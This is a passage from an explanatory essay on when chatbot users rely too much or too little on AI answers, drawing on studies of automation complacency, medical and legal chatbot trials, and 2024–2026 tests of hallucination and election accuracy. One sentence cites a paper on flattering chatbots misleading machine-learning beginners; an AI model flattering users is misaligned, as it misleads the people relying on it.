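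The share of errors Ines catches can therefore vary widely within one subject, depending on what she asks. Suppose she catches 95% of errors on points she already knows and 10% on points she doesn't. If 60 of every 100 errors concern points she knows, she will catch 61% overall. If only 20 do, she will catch 27%, which is too few to justify using the chatbot in the earlier lease example. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so even an expert's questions may mostly concern points she doesn't know. Ines will also overestimate her ability if she judges it by the errors she remembers catching.

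Experts also don't check everything they should. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. One noticed that an answer was illogical because the system hadn't accounted for two states being mutually exclusive. A reader without knowledge of the field could easily have missed this. But when answers came with full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. Others found wrong citations by chance. Because they were evaluating the system, these experts had more reason than most users to look for errors.

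Lawyers have made the same mistake with more serious consequences. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases invented by a language model. They suggest that skilled professionals accept plausible errors partly because they lack the time to evaluate them or don't know where the systems tend to fail. A database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinations by May 2026. Many of these involved people without lawyers, and the database can't show how often lawyers catch invented cases before filing. But lawyers can easily look up a case, so a lack of skill can't explain why some of them cited invented ones.

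### Experts, novices and people who overrate themselves

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a paper on how flattering chatbots mislead beginners in machine learning, argues that beginners struggle to ask good questions, pick out relevant advice and verify it. This suggests that experts should do better, but it isn't a comparison of the two groups.

*Do as AI Say* (2021), by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, compared doctors with different levels of expertise, though it did not test a chatbot. The doctors saw chest X-rays together with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but doctors with less expertise in the task did not. Wrong advice made the participants' diagnoses less accurate whether they thought it came from AI or from a person, so the radiologists' greater scepticism towards AI was evidently not enough to prevent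 errors.

Confidence in one's own knowledge can help people catch errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by H. P. Lee and colleagues, in which people more confident in their own ability at a task reported more critical thinking, while people more confident in AI reported less. But the survey relied on self-reports, and confidence can be misplaced.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju studied 249 people who solved logic problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the advice too little. Ibrahim and colleagues also list overestimating one's own abilities as a possible cause of underreliance.

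This is compatible with the worry that Ines accepts too much in subjects she knows, because people can be overconfident in two ways. Those who overrate their ability to answer a question will reject right answers in favour of their own wrong ones, which is disuse, while those who overrate their ability to recognise a wrong answer will accept errors they don't notice, which is misuse. Ines could do both. She might reject a correct answer about tuning, on which she has firm opinions, and accept a false one about the history of a factory because it sounds like the others she has read.

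### Complacency when automation rarely fails

People who can recognise errors may still stop looking for them. The best-known experiments on this come from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants kept a simulated aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine for faults. They were supposed to notice and respond to any fault the routine missed.

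For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the automation missed, compared with 82% for those with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants did it very well whether reliability was constant or not, so they could recognise the faults, but their other work drew their attention away.

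Dekker and Hollnagel object that complacency is a circular explanation, a state of mind inferred from the failure it is meant to explain. Their objection has less force here because the experimenters changed the reliability pattern and the number of tasks, then measured how many faults people missed.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Similarly, they concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice instead of looking for information oneself. An expert may still be better at recognising an error when looking for one, but if Ines asks about a piano part while a customer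 is waiting, she may not check the answer, despite her years of experience.

### Will fewer hallucinations mean less checking?

Illingworth writes that "the trouble with fewer mistakes is that we stop looking for them". Chatbots used to give Illingworth references that didn't exist, but they now rarely do. More often, the source is real but the summary claims more than the source does, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. If others have the same experience, people will have less reason to check just as the remaining errors become harder to spot.

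The flight experiment only partly supports this. Participants monitored the automation poorly when its reliability was constant, even at a low level, so the experiment doesn't show that people check less just because errors are rarer. They monitored it well when its reliability varied. A chatbot's reliability varies between subjects, but it may seem steadily reliable to users because they see only the errors they catch.

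Checking a chatbot also takes less constant attention than the simulator task did. The participants had to watch an engine display continuously, whereas Ines can read an answer when she has time. But each check takes more effort, because she may have to find a document, while they could see a fault by looking at a gauge.

If people do check less, they won't necessarily act on more false answers, as these invented figures show:

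| Chatbot's error rate | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 50% | 25 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 2% | 0% | 20 |

Ines will act on more false answers than before if the share of errors she misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. This happens if the error rate halves but she catches 50% of errors instead of 80%. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, however, she could stop checking altogether and be no worse off than at the start.

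Each error also takes longer to find when errors are rare. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. If checking caught every error, finding one would take 20 minutes on average at a 10% error rate and 100 minutes at 2%. When errors are that rare, someone who checks only answers with serious consequences may be using their time well. Checking less becomes misuse if they cut back more than the chatbot's accuracy justifies, or if right answers to easy questions lead them to stop checking hard ones.

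### Plausible answers and looked-up answers

People can check an answer by asking themselves whether it sounds right or by comparing it with a source. The first method takes seconds and can expose an answer that contradicts something they know. But a language model produces plausible text on nearly any subject, so many of its errors will pass this check. A precise figure such as 27% can even make a false sentence look as if someone has already checked it.

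An explanation from the chatbot may make this worse, because it gives people more plausible text to judge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

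Illingworth asks for the original source of every number and every statement worth repeating, then opens it to check whether it supports the claim in context. A chatbot can invent a source or a quotation from it, and checking only that the source exists would miss an exaggerated summary of a real paper.

Looking something up can also fail. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and made the chatbot's wrong answers match common misleading search results. On the mirror question, a 2001 study had shown self-recognition in bottlenose dolphins, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly say the elephants were first. Someone who opened one of those pages would have seen the chatbot's wrong answer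 repeated, and would have needed to compare the dates of the two studies to find the right one.

Participants who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall. But the same person was no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual, so those who consulted these tools more may have been better at finding answers anyway.

### Misuse and disuse in the same person

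A source can also make up for a lack of expertise, as when Ines checks a notice period against her lease. If she can't find a record of when a small piano factory closed, she has to rely on what sounds right. She may be quite wrong about which subjects she can check answers in.

A user can therefore rely on a chatbot too much in subjects they know (misuse) and too little in others (disuse). Suppose the chatbot is right 85% of the time about both pianos and leases. If Ines judges its answers about pianos by how they sound and catches 20% of the errors, she will act on 120 false answers in every 1,000. If she compared its answers about leases with the documents and caught 80% of the errors, she would act on only 30. With the values from the earlier lease example, she should stop asking about pianos and start asking about leases. Her mistake in both cases would be to assume that knowing a subject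 is the same as being able to check an answer about it.

She isn't misusing the chatbot if the errors she misses are harmless. If the harm from a false answer about pianos is 5 instead of 40, relying on the chatbot without any checking is worth 7.75, compared with 4 for a web search. A wrong date in a conversation with a customer is probably harmless, but one in a valuation may not be.

Yazan and colleagues found people who relied too much and people who relied too little, but they didn't compare how the same person treats subjects they know and subjects they don't. It isn't known how many people make both mistakes. To find out, researchers could plant errors in answers about both kinds of subject, let people choose what to ask, and record separately whether they doubted each answer, checked it and used it.

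## What do users lose or avoid by staying away from what they cannot check?

When Ines takes a question about her lease elsewhere, she escapes the chatbot's errors but is exposed to those of her fallback. She also gives up any help the chatbot would have given where the fallback fails. Suppose that out of 100 questions about leases, the chatbot would get 85 right and a web search would get 70 right:

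| | Search right | Search wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 62 | 23 | 85 |
| Chatbot wrong | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

She avoids eight of the chatbot's 15 errors by searching instead, but she loses 23 of its right answers. The search gets the other seven of those 15 questions wrong too. If the chatbot and the search shared more of their errors, she would avoid fewer errors and lose fewer right answers, but the difference would still be 15, the gap in accuracy between them.

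### What people use instead

In early 2026, KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked 1,343 adults where they had looked for health information in the past year. Of these, 80% had asked a health professional, 68% had used a search engine and 32% had used AI. The poll covers adults in general, not just those who avoid chatbots, and it doesn't count questions that people gave up on.

Search engines are a mediocre fallback for health questions. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) tested four search engines on yes-or-no questions and found the right answer in 50% to 70% of results and a wrong one in 10% to 15%. The best language models of the time did better, at about 80% according to *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*. But the search engines also failed more often on questions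 that were hard for the models, so searching instead wouldn't have avoided all of the models' errors. Many search engines also now show AI-written summaries, according to KFF, so someone who searches to avoid a chatbot may still read a language model's answer.

These tests did not include people doing the searching. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use either Google or Copilot, Microsoft's web-searching chatbot. The participants had to find services and benefits for people in invented situations, much as Ines might for her mother. Copilot users scored 68.2% on average and Google users 65.9%.

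Copilot users did clearly better than Google users on two of the eight tasks, and there was no clear difference on the other six. In one of the two, 84% of Copilot users named the right government service for arranging aged care, compared with 58% of Google users. The scoring may have favoured Copilot, because its users gave longer answers and lost no points for false statements. The experiment ended in January 2025 and used a free version, so a current chatbot may help more than Copilot did.

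A professional is usually a better fallback than a search, though professionals make mistakes too. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on cases that had reached regulators because the original decision about urgency was wrong. The checker got 91% of them right. This doesn't show that it is better than professionals in general, because the researchers chose cases that the first decision had got wrong.

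### What lay people gain from medical chatbots

A chatbot's score when tested alone can greatly overstate what people lose by avoiding it. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public ten clinical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what care to seek. Some participants had help from language models released in 2024, while others used whatever resources they normally would. Blanchard and colleagues report that the models did well alone, but the participants using them did worse than the models and no better than the other participants.

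Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) report in *SymptomAI* that diagnostic accuracy fell from about 95% for the models alone to about 35% when lay users used them. They attribute the fall largely to people leaving out or misdescribing important information.

If Ines doesn't ask about symptoms, her loss is the difference between what she would decide with the chatbot and without it. On average, this experiment found no benefit from the chatbot, so looking only at the 95% could lead her to overestimate that loss. In the earlier comparison of relying and avoiding, p should therefore be the chance that she ends up with the right answer, which may be far below the model's score. The result doesn't cover someone who would otherwise do nothing, because participants without a chatbot still had to look into the scenario and answer.

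Poor descriptions of symptoms aren't the only obstacle. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 study in which 600 adults in Germany read a real patient's account of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and could change their answer. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants couldn't leave anything out. Accuracy barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before and 54.2% after), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's.

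A review of 19 studies, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, suggests why ChatGPT's advice didn't help. The figures are average accuracy by the level of care a patient needed:

| Care needed | Lay people alone | Language models alone | Symptom apps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 67.9% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
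| Non-emergency | 70.8% | 94.1% | 69.7% |
| Self-care | 35.6% | 10.8% | 42.1% |

The models, which were GPT-4 and others of its time or older, seldom produced advice to stay at home. In the German trial, participants who saw ChatGPT's advice chose self-care in only 8.1% of the cases that called for it, down from 16.3%. Someone who already sees a doctor when in doubt would have lost little by ignoring such advice, and might have avoided an unnecessary appointment.

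Newer models may be more useful, but the evidence is slight. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with NHS 111 online, the British health service's symptom checker, on ten invented cases. Both models recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 missed one. NHS 111 got the other five cases right, but the models sometimes recommended emergency care unnecessarily.

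A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how it conducts the conversation. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, let 13,917 Fitbit users describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version left the user to lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a health professional.

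The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although doctors can normally examine patients and ask their own questions. But Breda and colleagues did not measure what users decided after reading the lists, and the German trial shows that people may gain nothing from advice they read. Still, the five versions differed only in their instructions, so Ines might get better answers about symptoms by asking an ordinary chatbot to interview her first.

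Ines could also use a chatbot to prepare for a conversation with someone who can check its answers. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared chatbots offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. People whose chatbot was designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit more often felt ready for it, and confident about what to ask, than people whose chatbot had minimal instructions. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show what people lose by avoiding one. But by avoiding the whole subject, Ines gives up the chance to ask for a list of questions about her mother's tablets and take it to the pharmacist, who could correct any false assumption before it did harm.

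### Why doctors gain less than they could

Doctors can judge medical advice much better than Ines can, but they also fail to get the full benefit of a good model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

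One explanation is disuse, since the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. But as *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the trial didn't test this or any other explanation. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and a fifth of the doctors with access had never used it before. The score also included points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a model could do well by filling in the form thoroughly without being much better at finding the right diagnosis.

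*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of disuse. In this trial of 97 doctors, those assigned to use AI diagnosed difficult kidney cases, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. They lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 178 instances, a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that had been right at first became wrong because of a bad suggestion.

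*From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up to the trial by Goh and colleagues, tested a version of GPT-4 with instructions to work collaboratively with the doctor. Bentegeac and colleagues report its results, which depended on how the doctor and the model worked together:

| Trial | Model | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
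| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scores, so the columns can't show whether GPT-5 helps doctors more than GPT-4 does. They also differed in what doctors without AI could consult. The kidney doctors without AI had no other resources, which probably made GPT-5's benefit look larger than it would be in a hospital.

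Getting help from a chatbot can also take time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

### Shopping and everyday searches

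Outside medicine, people who use a chatbot instead of a search engine often save effort without becoming more accurate. Yazan and colleagues describe several such experiments. In one, participants did equally well on 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing Chat and its ordinary search engine, but worked less and felt more successful with the chatbot. In another, people choosing between options opened fewer websites with ChatGPT than with Google and did no worse.

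In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, participants researched cars with either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model, which sometimes gave false product information. Those using the language model made fewer searches and tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where they chose less accurately. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the language model users were more satisfied even when their decisions were worse. A shopper who avoided the tool would have spent more time on the easy choices, where the tool was usually right, but made better decisions on the hard ones.

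### Does restricted use keep the chatbot where it helps least?

The effort saved can also be smaller than people think. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and others did them. People predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI users took 70.2 seconds and people working alone took 60.2. The AI users spent much of their time writing or pasting the prompt.

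Ines had little to gain by asking about simple facts she already knew, and these results suggest that she may also lose time by asking. Experience with AI may not correct this habit. Participants who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for participants who had started without it.

But Ines may need half an hour to write a polite letter to a customer who hasn't paid, and only a minute to check a draft. Yu and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty rather than by how easy the results were to check, and every task took less than five minutes. Judging by their averages, AI saved about 25 seconds on the harder versions, so the benefit may be greater on longer work.

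Users who limit a chatbot to what they can check are using it where it helps least if they ask about facts they already know, but not if they give it work that takes much longer to do than to check. A user who loses ten seconds on a simple task loses much less than one who fails to recover a deposit because she never asked the chatbot about it.

### Evidence of harm

Researchers know much more about people accepting false answers than about people missing out on right ones. Yazan and colleagues call underreliance "understudied". The review by Blanchard and colleagues lists how each study exposed participants to AI errors, but not how often participants turned down right answers. That omission makes sense in a review of hallucinations, but it means the literature can't be used to compare the two harms. A study that plants errors in half of a chatbot's answers, as Yazan and colleagues' did,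 can't measure what someone loses by avoiding a chatbot that is usually right.

Unlike a false answer, a question that nobody asks leaves no record for a court, a journalist or a researcher to examine. The kidney trial could count rejected advice only because every doctor in the AI group received the advice.

Evidence about the actual harm from false medical answers is also limited. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete questions about symptoms to be correct, but the researchers didn't measure misdiagnoses or delayed treatment. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* finds that research on whether people would follow a chatbot's medical advice relies largely on what they say they intend to do.

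In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip seeing a health professional, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary and others urgent, but the survey can't distinguish them. It also didn't measure how many people had come to harm because they avoided asking AI.

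### Who bears the cost

People without good alternatives lose the most by avoiding a chatbot. Someone who can't afford a doctor, for example, may otherwise have to guess. In the Gallup survey, 32% of people with household incomes below $24,000 said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason they used AI for health information was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

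These people also have less protection if the chatbot is wrong, because no doctor will look at its answer. KFF found that 42% of people who used AI for advice about physical health didn't follow up with a health professional. In a later KFF poll, most people who used AI or social media for health information were confident they could tell true from false, and few checked it with a doctor or another source.

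People with good alternatives may still use chatbots more. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, KFF found that adults with higher incomes and more education turned to AI for health advice more often. They may also get better answers. When Simmich and colleagues compared AI search tools in September 2024, all the paid ones were substantially more accurate than the free ones. Someone who avoids a free chatbot after a bad answer may be right about it but have no way to try a better one.

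Experts can gain as much from AI as novices when the cases are hard, even though they need less help. Some results are consistent with novices gaining more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. But *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference between the gains of mid-level and senior doctors. It tested 42 doctors on rare diseases before and after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same cases twice.

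Medical students also differ greatly from the lay people in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. The students worked from written cases and knew enough to recognise a plausible diagnosis. Lay people have more to learn from a good answer, but they may not know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to take seriously. The people who most need a chatbot's help may therefore get little of it unless the chatbot asks the right questions.

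Training may help people who know the field but have few resources. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. The gain was much larger than the US doctors had with GPT-4, but training, local resources and the choice of cases could each explain part of the difference.

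*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* notes that most evaluations have used English, so people who ask in other languages have less evidence for deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a commercial model on symptoms described in Japanese and found that it repeatedly understated the urgency of warning signs of serious illness. Japanese speakers who avoided that model would have escaped a dangerous error if they had called a doctor instead, but not if they had waited for the symptoms to pass.

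## Does restricted use adjust when chatbots improve?

Suppose the chatbot becomes much more accurate about leases next spring. Ines won't find out, because she no longer asks it about them. A pattern of use is an equilibrium if the user's own experience gives no reason to change it, and Ines gets no new experience in the subjects she avoids.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this trap the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People tend to repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They therefore find out when an option is worse than it first seemed, but if it is better, they stop choosing it and never get the results that would correct them. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and new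 options. People may therefore look averse to risk when they have only learned from too few tries.

Take a chatbot that is right 95% of the time about leases, and users who drop the subject at the first error they notice. If they notice a share m of its errors, then

share who have dropped the subject after n questions = 1 − (1 − 0.05m)ⁿ

After 20 questions, 64% of users who notice every error have dropped the subject. The table adds a worse chatbot and a better one:

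| Share of errors noticed | Chatbot right 80% of the time | Right 95% | Right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 64% | 18% |
| Half | 88% | 40% | 10% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the earlier lease example, the chatbot had to be right more than 88% of the time to be worth relying on unchecked. If it is right 95% of the time, most of the users who notice every error still stop using it for leases, which is disuse, even though they are the least likely to be harmed by its errors. If it is right 80% of the time, all the users who notice no errors keep relying on it, which is misuse. Both mistakes can last because neither group gets feedback. Users who have stopped asking about leases see no more answers, and those who keep asking don't learn which answers are wrong.

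Users also misjudge the chatbot when they rely on their own records. Its true error rate is 5%, but among users who notice every error and drop the subject after their first wrong answer, on average about 23% of the answers they have seen were wrong. Those still asking have seen no wrong answers. Someone who dropped the subject and trusted their record would think the chatbot was right 77% of the time, which is too low to justify going back.

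This can happen even if people don't drop a subject entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an option less often after a bad result. They collect less evidence about that option, so their underestimates last longer than their overestimates.

Denrell and March note that the bias shrinks when people learn slowly or remember past results less reliably, but that such people also stay longer with poor options. If users stopped asking a chatbot about leases at the third error in 20 questions rather than the first, 8% would abandon one that is right 95% of the time, instead of 64%. But only 60% would abandon one that is right 85% of the time, instead of 96%, and in the lease example all users of that chatbot would do better with a web search.

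Ines can still notice some improvement because she still asks the chatbot about pianos. Suppose its accuracy on pianos rises from 90% to 98% and she catches eight in ten errors. The chance that she notices no errors in 30 questions then rises from 8% to 62%, so noticing none would be fair evidence of improvement, unless she had become careless. To return to asking about leases, however, she would have to apply that evidence to a different subject. She readily generalized across subjects after one false date, but people seem to learn more from a model's failures than from its successes, and players in the betting game regained trust slowly.

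No published study appears to have followed the same users' trust through several versions of a chatbot, so it is unknown how often people start asking a chatbot about a subject again after they have stopped.

### How often chatbots are wrong in 2026

How much Ines is missing depends on how accurate chatbots now are on the subjects she avoids. Voting is a useful comparison with leases because both have local rules and mistakes can have serious consequences. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and postal voting procedures in the United States differ between states and change with every election.

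The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, which the US public radio network NPR reported on shortly before the November 2026 midterms (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Researchers put popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

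The seven chatbots differed greatly in accuracy on voting questions. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven gave about the same number of answers, the other four together were wrong or outdated about 7% of the time. A voter who gave up on all chatbots after using the worst one would have judged the best ones unfairly.

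According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of their testing through an API, an interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. That weakens the objection, though the comparison was internal. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so Copilot's figure may already be out of date.

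Other tests from 2026 found more errors. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which error rates reached 48%.

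These figures count different things. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false, and a long one has more chances to go wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with one claim has a 2% chance of containing an error, one with ten claims has an 18% chance, and one with 30 has a 45% chance. OpenAI's own figures show the same effect. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. Ines needs the error rate for whatever she acts on, which may be one date or a whole page of advice.

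The developers' more recent reports don't settle the question. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, lists only one test, which used cases that users had flagged. These cases leave out errors that nobody noticed and are likely to be harder than ordinary questions.

Obscure questions remain risky, especially in medicine and law. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of models on concepts that don't exist, these fields are full of rare terms, and people rely on models there because they lack expertise. *HalluHard* (2026), a test using longer conversations, found that models also repeat some of their incorrect references in later answers, so asking again in the same conversation is a poor way to check.

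What a model does when it doesn't know also matters, since a refusal can't mislead anyone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models for facts beyond their knowledge and measured

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

Google's smaller Gemma models scored 89–97%, meaning they almost always guessed. Claude models averaged 11%, but Claude did poorly on the voting test, which poses a different problem. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current has to come from web pages it finds. A model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact may still repeat an old deadline from one of those pages.

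A chatbot's error rate also has to be compared with that of whatever people would use instead. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

### Would a rule from 2024 still be right?

To find out whether chatbots have improved, researchers need to give older and newer models the same test. OpenAI warns that scores from its different system cards are generally not comparable because the questions and grading change.

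The closest match comes from software. Programmers install ready-made components, called packages, by name from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2023 and 2024. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared how often older and newer small models invented academic references. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted hallucinations in conversations about stroke symptoms. For news, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites yearly tests of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

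| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, as a share of packages named | 5.2% (average of commercial models, 2024) | 3.6–5.0% (models tested in April 2026) |
| Invented references, OpenAI | 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Invented references, Anthropic | 48.8% (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Hallucinations about stroke | 27 (models tested in October 2025) | 6 (models tested in June 2026) |
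| False claims in response to news prompts | 18% (August 2024) | 35% (August 2025) |

Improvement has been uneven. The best 2024 model in the package test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, about the same as the best 2026 model. The models with downloadable weights were much worse in 2024, at 21.7%, but the one in the newer group, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up. The comparison may slightly favor the newer models, because their rates fell by about a fifth when Churilov checked names against the live registries and excluded some false positives, and the 2024 figures have had no such correction. It may also understate the improvement, because Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning and the Claude models without extended thinking, and more capable models have come out since.

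The stroke figures are totals for each group of models, so they depend partly on how many models each group contained. Three critical mistakes also remained in the June 2026 group, and a drop in total errors is not good news for patients if the dangerous ones are the last to disappear.

In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects (2024) asked more than 40 election officials and AI experts to rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. About half the answers were inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Fortune (2024) reported that four of the five models wrongly said people in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state allows registration on election day. About 19% of the answers from OpenAI's model were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024). ChatGPT's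 error rate of one in ten in October 2026 suggests progress, but the two tests used different questions and scoring.

Someone who learned in 2024 to get election deadlines from an official website should still do so. The website is free and reliable, so a chatbot would have to be right far more than 90% of the time to replace it. A programmer who learned to look up unfamiliar packages before installing them should also keep the habit.

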